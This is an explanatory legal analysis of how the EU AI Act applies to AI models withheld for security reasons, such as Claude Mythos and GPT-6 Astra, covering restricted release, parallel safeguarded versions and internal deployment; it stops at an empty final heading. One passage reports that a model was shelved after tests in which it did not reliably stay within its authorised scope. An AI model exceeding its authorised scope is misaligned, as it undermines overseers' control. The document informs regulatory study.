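# How the EU AI Act and other AI laws apply to models withheld for security reasons

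## Withheld AI models and the basics of the AI Act

A withheld AI model is one that its developer keeps from general release, wholly or in its full-capability version, for security reasons. A prominent example is Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that the US developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, saying it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to about a dozen named organisations and some 40 others, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on companies that develop powerful models. Most of those duties begin when a company first makes a model available on the EU market. Restricted release, meaning supply only to users whom the developer has selected or vetted, may or may not count as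 making a model available.

### The models that developers withheld in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and test results, attributes the decision to withhold the model mainly to its skill at hacking. During testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's own makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Defenders can repair such flaws once they learn of them, but attackers can also exploit them, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. A footnote in the card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's set of commitments on dangerous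 capabilities.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch members: Anthropic itself, the non-profit Linux Foundation and ten other companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Partners reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free credits. After that, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, tokens being the units of text that a model reads and writes.

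Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. They are in more than fifteen countries, according to the company's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic now sells two versions of one model. The public version, Claude Fable, has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. The restricted version, Claude Mythos, has fewer safeguards and is sold to organisations that have passed a verification programme. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November 2026. The two can perform almost equally well outside the sensitive fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to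 tasks that triggered the safeguards.

OpenAI divided its flagship model in a similar way. On 3 September 2026 it launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an in-house scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. The rating means the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version will review code for security and write patches. It refuses to produce proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of an attack), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI announced that access to the most advanced cyber capabilities would be more limited, and Axios reported that only a small group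 of trusted testers would have them.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In early November, the list of releases on OpenAI's website included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, two other models of that generation, but not Astra, which is consistent with the report. Anthropic worried about what people would do with Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI's tests exposed a fault in the model's own behaviour. This difference matters little at first under the AI Act, because the definition of placing a model on the market does not refer to motive.

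The most recent case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 and which also has the critical rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reported that paying subscribers received it with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI says also restrict some legitimate security research. At launch, even vetted defenders had no special version of it. Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, still supplied earlier models, and OpenAI gave no date for adding Astra.

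### The lead of internal models

A developer's staff usually work with a new model before anyone else. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to cause damage inside its infrastructure. METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, reported in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that internal models are generally about two months ahead of public ones.

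Evidence from the autumn supports the same conclusion. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found three recent models that Anthropic had not released, according to The Indian Express' summary in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their training had ended in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026, so the oldest had existed for at least two months by October. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Time since training is only a rough measure of a lead in ability, though, and part of the delay may be ordinary launch preparation.

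Two months is significant because of the work an internal model does in that time. METR estimated from test scores that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model also reported being about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, though this figure comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves less weight. Still, if a law applies only when a model goes on sale, the regulator can act only after the model has helped to build its successor.

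Outsiders also depend on the developer for information about such models. Anthropic invited METR in, then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. A legal duty to document and report on a model would not depend on an invitation, which is one reason to ask whether the AI Act creates such a duty for models that stay in-house.

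### Five cases

The arrangements differ in who uses the model, where, and in which version. Five cases cover them:

1. The developer trains and tests the model and makes no other use of it. GPT-6.1 Astra belongs here if OpenAI's staff do not work with it.
2. Only the developer's staff use the model, for example to write code or run experiments. This is internal deployment, and Mythos Preview was in this position from 24 February 2026 until the first partners received it.
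3. Selected partners use the model, and none of them is in the EU. Mythos 5, an earlier version in the Mythos line, came close to this when Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after an interruption connected with US export controls.
4. Selected partners or public agencies in the EU use the model. An agency that receives it only for testing counts as well.
5. The developer sells a safeguarded version in the EU and restricts the full-capability version. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 fit this description, as does GPT-6 Astra, provided that the public version is on sale in the EU.

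One model can pass through several of these cases within weeks. Mythos Preview went from case 1 to case 2 in February. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks when Anthropic made its announcement, so it had reached case 3 or case 4 before 7 April. It is hard to tell which from a list of partners. The eleven outside launch members all have their headquarters in the United States, but companies such as Google and Microsoft also employ engineers in the EU. How much the engineers' location matters depends on the legal test for market placement.

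### The terms of the Act

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Act also binds companies outside the EU that place models or AI systems on the EU market, so being American does not exempt Anthropic or OpenAI.

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained core, and a system combines a model with other components, such as an interface or tools, so that people can use it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. Customers can use a withheld model through a system. Claude Security, an Anthropic product for businesses, runs on Mythos 5.2, and its customers don't have to pass the verification required for direct access to the model.

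Two events trigger duties under the Act. Placing on the market means first making a model or system available on the EU market, which includes supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU, including the provider's own use, and applies only to systems, not models.

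The duties fall mainly on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose AI models in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). That statement is about the company's models in general, so it does not show that Anthropic regards Mythos Preview as a model on the EU market.

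The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different systems. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion matters most for cases 1 and 2. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

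The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"), whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the provider can contest the classification. The presumption depends only on training compute, so it applies however few users the model has. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider the number of users when it does. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

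The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models (the Guidelines) explain how it reads the Act. For example, as a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only systemic-risk models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance in another way.

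### The dates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them, including by issuing fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the first two dates. If the model reached the EU market that April, Anthropic had duties that the Commission could not enforce for almost four months. GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra all appeared after enforcement began. The extra time until 2027 applies to none of these models, since it depends on when a model reached the market, not when the developer built it. METR learned of an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company has never released. If Anthropic placed that model on the EU market today, the duties would apply at once.

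## When a restricted release counts as placing a model on the EU market

A restricted release counts as placing a model on the EU market if the developer, in the course of its business, supplies the model to even one user in that market. The Act has no exception for small or vetted groups of users. It is harder to tell whether a release counts when a US partner's staff use the model in Europe, or when the developer sells a safeguarded version in the EU but restricts the full one.

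### The two definitions

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU (Article 3(9)). Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free (Article 3(10)). The EU took this wording from its older rules on products such as toys and machinery. The Guidelines refer companies to the European Commission's handbook to those rules, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), for the general meaning of market placement. The Blue Guide does not bind the courts either, and the Commission wrote it mainly for physical goods, so it applies only loosely to a model that customers reach over the internet.

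The word "first" refers to the EU market. Even if US customers have used a model for a year, it is placed on the EU market only when it is first made available there. Placement happens once, and a developer does not undo it by later withdrawing the model or restricting it to fewer users.

"Supply" is a broad term. The European Commission's *What does it mean 'making available a product on the Union market'?*, a page on energy-efficient products, explains making available as any supply in the course of a commercial activity. EDANA (2026), the nonwoven fabrics trade association, adds in a guide that draws on the Blue Guide that supply includes any offer that could lead to actual supply of an already manufactured product. On that reading, a developer can place a finished model on the market by offering access to it, before anyone in the EU has used it. Anthropic invited about 150 organisations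 to join the Mythos programme after the launch, and an invitation to one in the EU would probably have been enough. An online form for companies to apply for vetting is a weaker case, because the developer has not yet offered access to any particular applicant.

The phrase "for distribution or use" covers intermediaries as well as end users. Anthropic supplies Mythos for distribution when it provides the model to Amazon, Google or Microsoft so that their cloud customers can access it, and for use when it gives a bank access to check the bank's own code.

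The supply must also take place in the course of a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, this means a business-related context, which depends on factors such as how regularly the supplier provides the product and the supplier's intentions. The 2022 edition is broader than earlier guidance, and the law firm Cooley (2022) notes that the Commission removed a statement that sales between consumers are generally not commercial. A company that trains models to sell access to them will nearly always meet this condition. The supply can be commercial even if the customer doesn't pay, so the free credits that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners do not exempt the model from the Act.

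None of these elements requires release to the public. Where the legislators wanted something to be public, they said so. Providers must make a summary of the training data publicly available, and the exemptions for open-source models apply only if the developer makes the weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) publicly available. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) contain no such words. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which suggests that the legislators expected several forms of release, although the word "market" could be read as implying an offer to customers in general.

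### The Commission's examples

Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. In six, a developer makes the model itself available in the EU for the first time, through a software library, an API, a public download site, a physical copy, a cloud service or a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. In two others, the model is part of a product, either a chatbot on a website or an application in an app store. The remaining example, a model that a company uses in its internal processes, matters mainly for developers that do not supply the model to anyone.

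Project Glasswing closely fits the examples because partners reach Mythos through Anthropic's programming interface or cloud services. The word "public" appears only in the example about download sites, and the example of a copy on a customer's infrastructure necessarily involves a single customer. The list is also open-ended. In its question-and-answer page on the Guidelines, the European Commission describes placement as first availability through programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services, integration into applications "or other means", and says each case needs its own assessment.

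A model also counts as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into the provider's own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. This rule appears in Recital 97 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, and the European Commission repeats it in paragraph 56 of the Guidelines. Mythos 5.2, for example, is the model behind Claude Security. If Anthropic sells Claude Security in the EU, it has placed Mythos 5.2 on the EU market, even if no organisation there has direct access to the model.

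### One vetted customer in the EU

In case 4, where selected partners or agencies in the EU use the model, a single customer is enough for the model to count as placed on the market. Under paragraph 57 of the Guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market, and its developer as the provider, once the developer first makes it available to "a downstream actor on the Union market", meaning a company that builds the model into a system. The paragraph refers to one such company and sets no minimum number. Article 3(10) treats supply for use in the same way as supply for distribution, so a customer that only runs the model on its own code also counts.

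The number of users matters when the Commission considers designating a model as a systemic-risk model. The legislators therefore knew how to make the law depend on a model's reach, but they did this in the classification rules and not in the definition of market placement.

It is less certain that giving a public agency free access counts as placing a model on the market. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA is not a business, but the definition concerns the activity in which the supply takes place, and Anthropic is a business that sells the same model to others. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported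 that ENISA was to join Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic also supplied companies. The access therefore looks like part of Anthropic's ordinary business.

The opposing argument is that an agency testing a model to learn what attackers could do with it is not a customer in the usual sense. If every test by a public body counted as placing the model on the market, developers would have a reason to refuse such tests until they were ready to launch. The Act also gives the Commission power to obtain access to models for evaluation, and it would be odd if a developer placed a model on the market merely by obeying its regulator. This last point helps Anthropic only a little, because the AI Office, not ENISA, supervises models under the Act.

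ENISA's access to Mythos 5 probably counted as commercial supply, because Anthropic provided a finished product under a programme it also ran for paying users. A one-off test of an unfinished model by a public body, with no prospective customers, would be much harder to fit within the definition.

### Partners outside the EU

In case 3, all the selected partners are outside the EU. If they use the model only outside the EU and build nothing with it that reaches the EU, the release does not place the model on the EU market. Few large companies meet these conditions, and partners such as Google and Microsoft have engineers in EU countries.

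Suppose an engineer in Dublin uses Mythos through a US partner's account. On a literal reading, this is use in the EU, and if Anthropic knows that the account covers staff in Dublin, it supplies the model for that use. Anthropic could reply that it supplied the model to a US company in the United States, that the company decided which employees would use it, and that an employer does not put a tool on a market by giving it to its own staff. The Guidelines do not address this question.

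Much would depend on the contract and on what the developer knew. If Anthropic contracted with the partner's Irish subsidiary, or issued accounts to engineers it knew were in Dublin, it would struggle to deny that it had supplied the model on the EU market. If the contract confined use to US sites and the partner broke that term, Anthropic would have a good defence. The Commission has taken a similar approach to transparency duties. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude duties that would arise solely from "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" of an AI system's output. The law firm adds that providers do not know what they must do to qualify for this exclusion.

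The Act can also apply to a model regardless of whom Anthropic supplied in the EU. Paragraph 58 of the Guidelines covers a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then builds it into an AI system. If that company places the system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at that moment. The Commission's reason is that all general-purpose AI models used in the EU should comply with the Act.

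Putting a system into service includes the system provider's own use of it. A US partner might build Mythos into a scanner that looks for flaws in code and then run the scanner in its Dublin office. Under paragraph 58, the model would then probably be on the EU market, even if the partner sold nothing to anyone in the EU. This largely answers the question about EU staff, at least for partners that build their own tools with the model. Software that a partner has only repaired using Mythos does not contain the model, so a partner can sell a repaired browser in the EU without placing Mythos on the market.

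The Commission allows one exception, in paragraph 59 of the Guidelines. The developer is not the provider if it has excluded distribution and use of the model on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. A developer that merely chooses American partners has not met this condition, because it has not prohibited distribution or use in the EU. The Guidelines do not specify what form an exclusion must take. Slaughter and May point out that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems suggest that restrictions in a developer's terms of use may not be enough. Those guidelines concern AI systems rather than models, but a cautious developer would not rely on its terms of use alone.

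A developer with a short list of vetted partners can do more to keep its model out of the EU than one that sells to the public. It can put the ban into each contract, block connections from EU addresses and ask partners to confirm where their staff work. The exception requires the developer to exclude the EU market, and a US export restriction would not necessarily achieve that. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported that the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required Anthropic to block access for foreign nationals. A rule based on nationality keeps out a French engineer in California but not an American engineer in Paris.

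If a partner ignores an effective exclusion and sells or uses its system in the EU, the Act still applies to the model, and under paragraph 59 the partner becomes the model's provider. The partner would then owe documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, evaluations and risk assessments, even though it did not train the model and may not be able to inspect it. Slaughter and May see "a degree of legal fiction" in a similar rule, under which a business that substantially changes a high-risk AI system takes over its provider's duties. The difficulty would be greater with a withheld model, because its developer has security reasons for keeping the details secret. Partners therefore have good reason to ask before they deploy anything in Europe.

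Using a model's output in the EU is separate from placing the model on the EU market. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS asks whether the Act would reach a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack software there. CMS finds the answer unclear and refers to a provision that extends the Act to cases where an AI system's output is used in the EU. That provision concerns providers and deployers (professional users) of AI systems. The duties for models still depend on market placement, so an attack on a European company with a model that was never available in Europe would not by itself trigger them.

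### Two versions of one model

In Case 5, the developer sells a safeguarded version in the EU and provides a full-capability version to selected users. If the two are legally one model, selling the safeguarded version also places the full-capability version on the EU market, even if no one in the EU has access to the latter. If they are two models, the developer could comply with the Act for the safeguarded version and argue that the Act does not apply to the full-capability version.

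The Act does not define "model". The European Commission adopts a broad meaning in paragraph 23 of the Guidelines, because developers change models so continuously that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main round of training on a large body of data, which builds general capabilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after market placement, belongs to the same model. Different considerations apply if another company changes the model.

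Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate the effect. Anthropic describes them as one model with different safeguards. On that description, both come from a single pre-training run, and the differences between them arose later. Outside observers described the previous pair similarly. Techzine called Fable 5 the publicly available version of Mythos, and CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) called it "a guardrailed version".

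A developer can add safeguards by training a model further so that it refuses certain requests, which gives the two versions different weights, or by adding separate filters that check questions and answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. The legal result under paragraph 23 is the same either way, because both kinds of work follow the pre-training run. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, it has placed the model underlying Mythos 5.1 on the market. This would hold even though, as Bloomberg reported, ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1. GPT-6 Astra is in the same position if OpenAI's trusted testers use the same underlying model as the public.

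The reasoning also applies to successive versions, though the version number alone is not enough to tell whether a release is a new model. If Anthropic made version 5.1 by training version 5 further, the two are one model, which was placed on the market when version 5 was first sold in the EU. If 5.1 came from a new pre-training run, it is a new model with its own placement date.

The versions could reasonably be treated separately. Paragraph 23 is part of a discussion of how long a provider's duties last, and it refers to different stages of development, whereas Anthropic offers Fable and Mythos side by side. Also, according to the Commission's page on product rules, the concept of making available applies to individual units or products. Selling one unit in the EU does not place another unit, kept in a warehouse abroad, on the EU market. Anthropic could therefore argue that offering Fable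 in the EU does not place Mythos on the market there.

A further argument comes from the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type, as the European Commission notes in paragraph 61 of the Guidelines. According to CMS's summary of the 2022 edition, a software change can have this effect if it alters the product's intended functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A version that writes working attacks differs in performance from one that refuses. Under the Guidelines, another company can also create a new model by significantly changing an existing model's capabilities or systemic risk. It may seem arbitrary that the same change creates no new model when the original developer makes it.

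These arguments are weaker than they first appear. A model supplied over the internet has no separate units like those of a physical product. The provider runs copies of the same weights for all its customers, and the Act applies its duties to the model, not to each copy. When another company modifies a model, the Commission's usual sign that the result is a new model is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing or adding safeguards would normally take far less, so it would not create a new model even if another company did it. The Commission says it treats outsiders differently because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes by others will affect systemic risk. That reason does not apply to the provider's own unrestricted version, because the provider can foresee what that version will do.

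Paragraph 40 of the Guidelines also supports treating the versions as one model. A provider may try to show that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for this, because the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. Letting safeguards divide one model into two, with the riskier version outside the Act, would fit poorly with that position. The one-model reading is therefore stronger, and the Commission has stated that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. A court could still prefer a narrower reading, since neither the articles nor the recitals expressly settle how to treat versions that a provider offers in parallel.

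### Public statements about Mythos

The Commission's first recorded comment came on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reports that the Commission said it was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including cybersecurity models that were "not yet available in the EU". If those words carry their legal meaning, Mythos Preview was not on the EU market at that date. But they are Reuters' paraphrase of a press briefing, and they don't show whether the Commission had considered engineers in Europe who work for US partners.

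At the same briefing, Regnier said that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice and that the Code required it to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (RTÉ published this fuller quotation). Taken literally, this is wider than the Act, whose duties for providers depend on a model being placed on the market. The remark is easier to justify for a model that a developer is preparing to sell in the EU than for one it never intends to offer there, because a provider must do some of its risk assessment before the launch.

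Regnier went further on 7 May. *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), a Russian-language article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was obliged to give the Commission assurances and to reduce the risks from its services. He added that this was not a question of access, since the EU had adopted laws that allowed it to respond to such risks. He was referring to both the AI Act and cybersecurity legislation. In the quoted remarks, he did not explain how Mythos Preview met the definition of being placed on the market.

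The day before, Members of the European Parliament had debated the cybersecurity risks of such models. Anthropic had refused to take part. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, described the powers the Commission would gain in August. In Agence Europe's account, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, she did not address whether Mythos was on the EU market.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and three days later the US government ordered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Euronews (2026) reported that the order cut off Europeans among others, so Fable 5 had already reached users in the EU. Regnier commented that a new generation of highly capable models was beginning to "reach the market", but he was speaking of models in general, and it would be a stretch to read this as a legal finding about Mythos 5. On the one-model reading, however, Anthropic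 placed Mythos 5 on the EU market when it released Fable 5 there, and the shutdown did not reverse that. The later period when only US organisations could use Mythos 5 would then look like case 3 but have the legal consequences of case 5.

Regnier did not mention market placement either when confirming in September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic does not appear to have stated publicly whether it regards any version of Mythos as a model on the EU market. The closest it has come is the general statement about its Irish subsidiary in the system card for Mythos Preview. A company representative declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about ENISA's access.

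## Whether the Act covers a model used only inside its developer

No article of the AI Act states whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. On the better reading, the Act covers such a model once staff in the EU use it through an internal tool, at least if it is a systemic-risk model. If all of the model's users work in the United States, the developer probably has no duties for it under the Act, unless the model is a version of one that the developer already sells in the EU.

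### The gap between models and systems

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose AI models, it lists only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use (Article 3(11)), so the Act can cover an internal system before any customer has seen it. The articles contain no equivalent rule for models.

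The difference matters because the duties on systemic risk apply to models. The rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for, and helping engineers write code is not normally one of the heavily regulated uses, such as screening job applicants. A developer could therefore accept that its internal coding tool is a system under the Act and still have very few duties.

A developer may use a model internally only until its release, or for the model's whole life. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, says GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. If a developer later markets a model, its duties also cover some of what it did beforehand. It is less clear what applies to a model that never leaves the company.

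### The route through internal systems

Pistillo argues in detail that the Act covers models used only inside their developer. He says staff rarely use a model on its own. An AI agent that writes code, for example, needs an interface, access to the company's existing code and permission to run programs. Once a developer has added these components, the model is part of an AI system.

The developer then puts that system into service by making it available to its own staff in the EU. The Act doesn't define "supply", which Pistillo takes to mean making available, and its definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company. The system doesn't need a commercial purpose either. If the provider designed it for internal work, that is its intended purpose.

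The last step relies on the integration rule in Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service. The duties for models then apply alongside any duties for the system. The European Commission does not limit this rule to systems that customers use.

If staff at Anthropic's Irish subsidiary received a coding assistant running on Mythos Preview when internal use began in February 2026, then under this argument Anthropic placed the model on the EU market six weeks before announcing it. The Commission's reported remark in April that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were "not yet available in the EU" would then be legally wrong.

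This route would bring nearly all internal uses under the Act. Pistillo accepts that the Act does not cover a model that isn't part of a system until the model is released, but he expects such models to be rare, since a model without tools or an interface is of little use to the company. The exception would mostly apply to models in case 1, which the developer trains and tests but does not use.

He also argues from the purpose of the Act. An internal system built on a narrow, less capable model would fall under the Act as a system. If general-purpose models and the systems containing them were exempt, the Act would cover the less dangerous technology but not the more dangerous. But an internal system containing a general-purpose model is still a system, so the rules for systems can apply to it even if the rules for models do not. The duties lost would mainly be those on systemic risk.

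Pistillo's position has become slightly more cautious. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published a summary of his earlier memorandum in 2025. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* concluded that deploying "an AI model or system" inside a company triggers the Act. In the May 2026 version, Pistillo applies that conclusion only to systems. He now considers a model covered only if it is integrated into a system or is itself placed on the market.

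### A broad reading of market placement

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument that doesn't depend on an AI system. Supply counts as commercial if it happens in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law, which covers goods such as timber and coffee, defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. On that basis, a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff for their work.

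This is the weaker argument. Pistillo himself doubts that it fits the natural meaning of placing something on the market, and he finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. The comparison with the deforestation law can also count against him, because that law includes a trader's own use in the definition, whereas the AI Act mentions own use only when defining putting into service.

### Staff in the EU and output used there

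Two other provisions extend the Act to systems a developer uses internally. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the EU. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the definition includes professional internal use. Pistillo suggests that engineers working in the EU for a foreign developer could be deployers when they use its internal coding agent.

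The employer is more plausibly the deployer, because staff use such tools under its authority. For an engineer in Dublin, the employer would often be an Irish subsidiary. In either case, the provision concerns systems and does not by itself create duties for the model. But the same facts tend to show that the developer has put the system into service, which supports the case for coverage. If the US parent supplies the tool to its Irish subsidiary, it is supplying a deployer for first use in the EU. That meets the definition of putting into service in Article 3(11) without relying on the developer's own use. Recital 97 then brings the model within the Act.

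Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their AI system's output in the EU. Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its EU staff, who use them in their work.

Article 2(1)(c) could also cover reports of security flaws. Suppose Anthropic's engineers in San Francisco run an unreleased model on a popular open-source program, find a flaw and send the model's report to a maintainer in Berlin. The report is an AI system's output, and the maintainer uses it in the EU to write a fix, so the provision, read literally, applies to Anthropic. Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the EU, and a report addressed to someone in Berlin meets that test too.

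The result is less certain if the engineers confirm the flaw and write their own report, because the maintainer then relies on text that a person wrote. The link to Europe is weaker still if Anthropic reports the flaw to a US software company and Europeans later download the repaired program. If that were enough, a foreign developer would come under the Act whenever its internal tools contributed a few lines of code to software sold in Europe.

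Even where Article 2(1)(c) applies, it would have little effect. It covers the AI system, and a tool that searches for software flaws would rarely be classed as high-risk. The model would remain outside the Act because Recital 97 requires the provider to put the system into service or make it available on the market, and Anthropic does neither in the EU by sending a report to Berlin. There is also a practical reason to avoid a broader reading, since a developer might stop warning European users about flaws in their software if one free report exposed it to all the duties for a systemic-risk model.

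A paid service would be harder to exclude from the Act. If Anthropic used the unreleased model to examine European customers' code and sold them the findings, the customers would never use the model themselves, but Anthropic could not provide the service without it. The rest of Recital 97 deals with internal processes of this kind.

### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 exempts some internal uses from the duties for models. The exemption applies only when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons.

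The exemption is good evidence that the legislators thought some internal uses could trigger the duties. They would have had no reason to exempt part of internal use if none of it could count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission draws the same conclusion in paragraph 53 of the Guidelines, where its examples of placing a model on the market include using the model for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

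That example goes further than the integration rule because it does not mention an AI system. Pistillo cites it to support his broader reading of market placement. The same objection applies to it, since it treats a company's own use as supplying the market.

Neither the recital nor the Guidelines explain when a process is essential. Screening requests to a public chatbot for signs of an attack is probably essential if the developer would not run the chatbot without it, but drafting the staff newsletter is not. In the paid service described above, the model does the work customers pay for, so the first condition is clearly not met.

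Research and coding are harder to classify. Anthropic could presumably still supply its existing products without its most capable internal model, but METR's findings suggest that it would develop new ones more slowly. This work may be exempt if "essential" means that the developer could not provide its products at all without the model. It is covered if "essential" means that the developer needs the model to provide its products in their current form and at its current speed. The first meaning is closer to ordinary usage, but it would exempt the internal use that causes the most concern.

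The second condition depends on whom the use affects. Pistillo mentions human resources and legal departments among the possible internal users. A human resources department that ranks job applicants with an unreleased model affects the applicants' rights, even if no customer sees the result. Research that processes personal data could also fail this condition, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU.

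### The sentence on systemic-risk models

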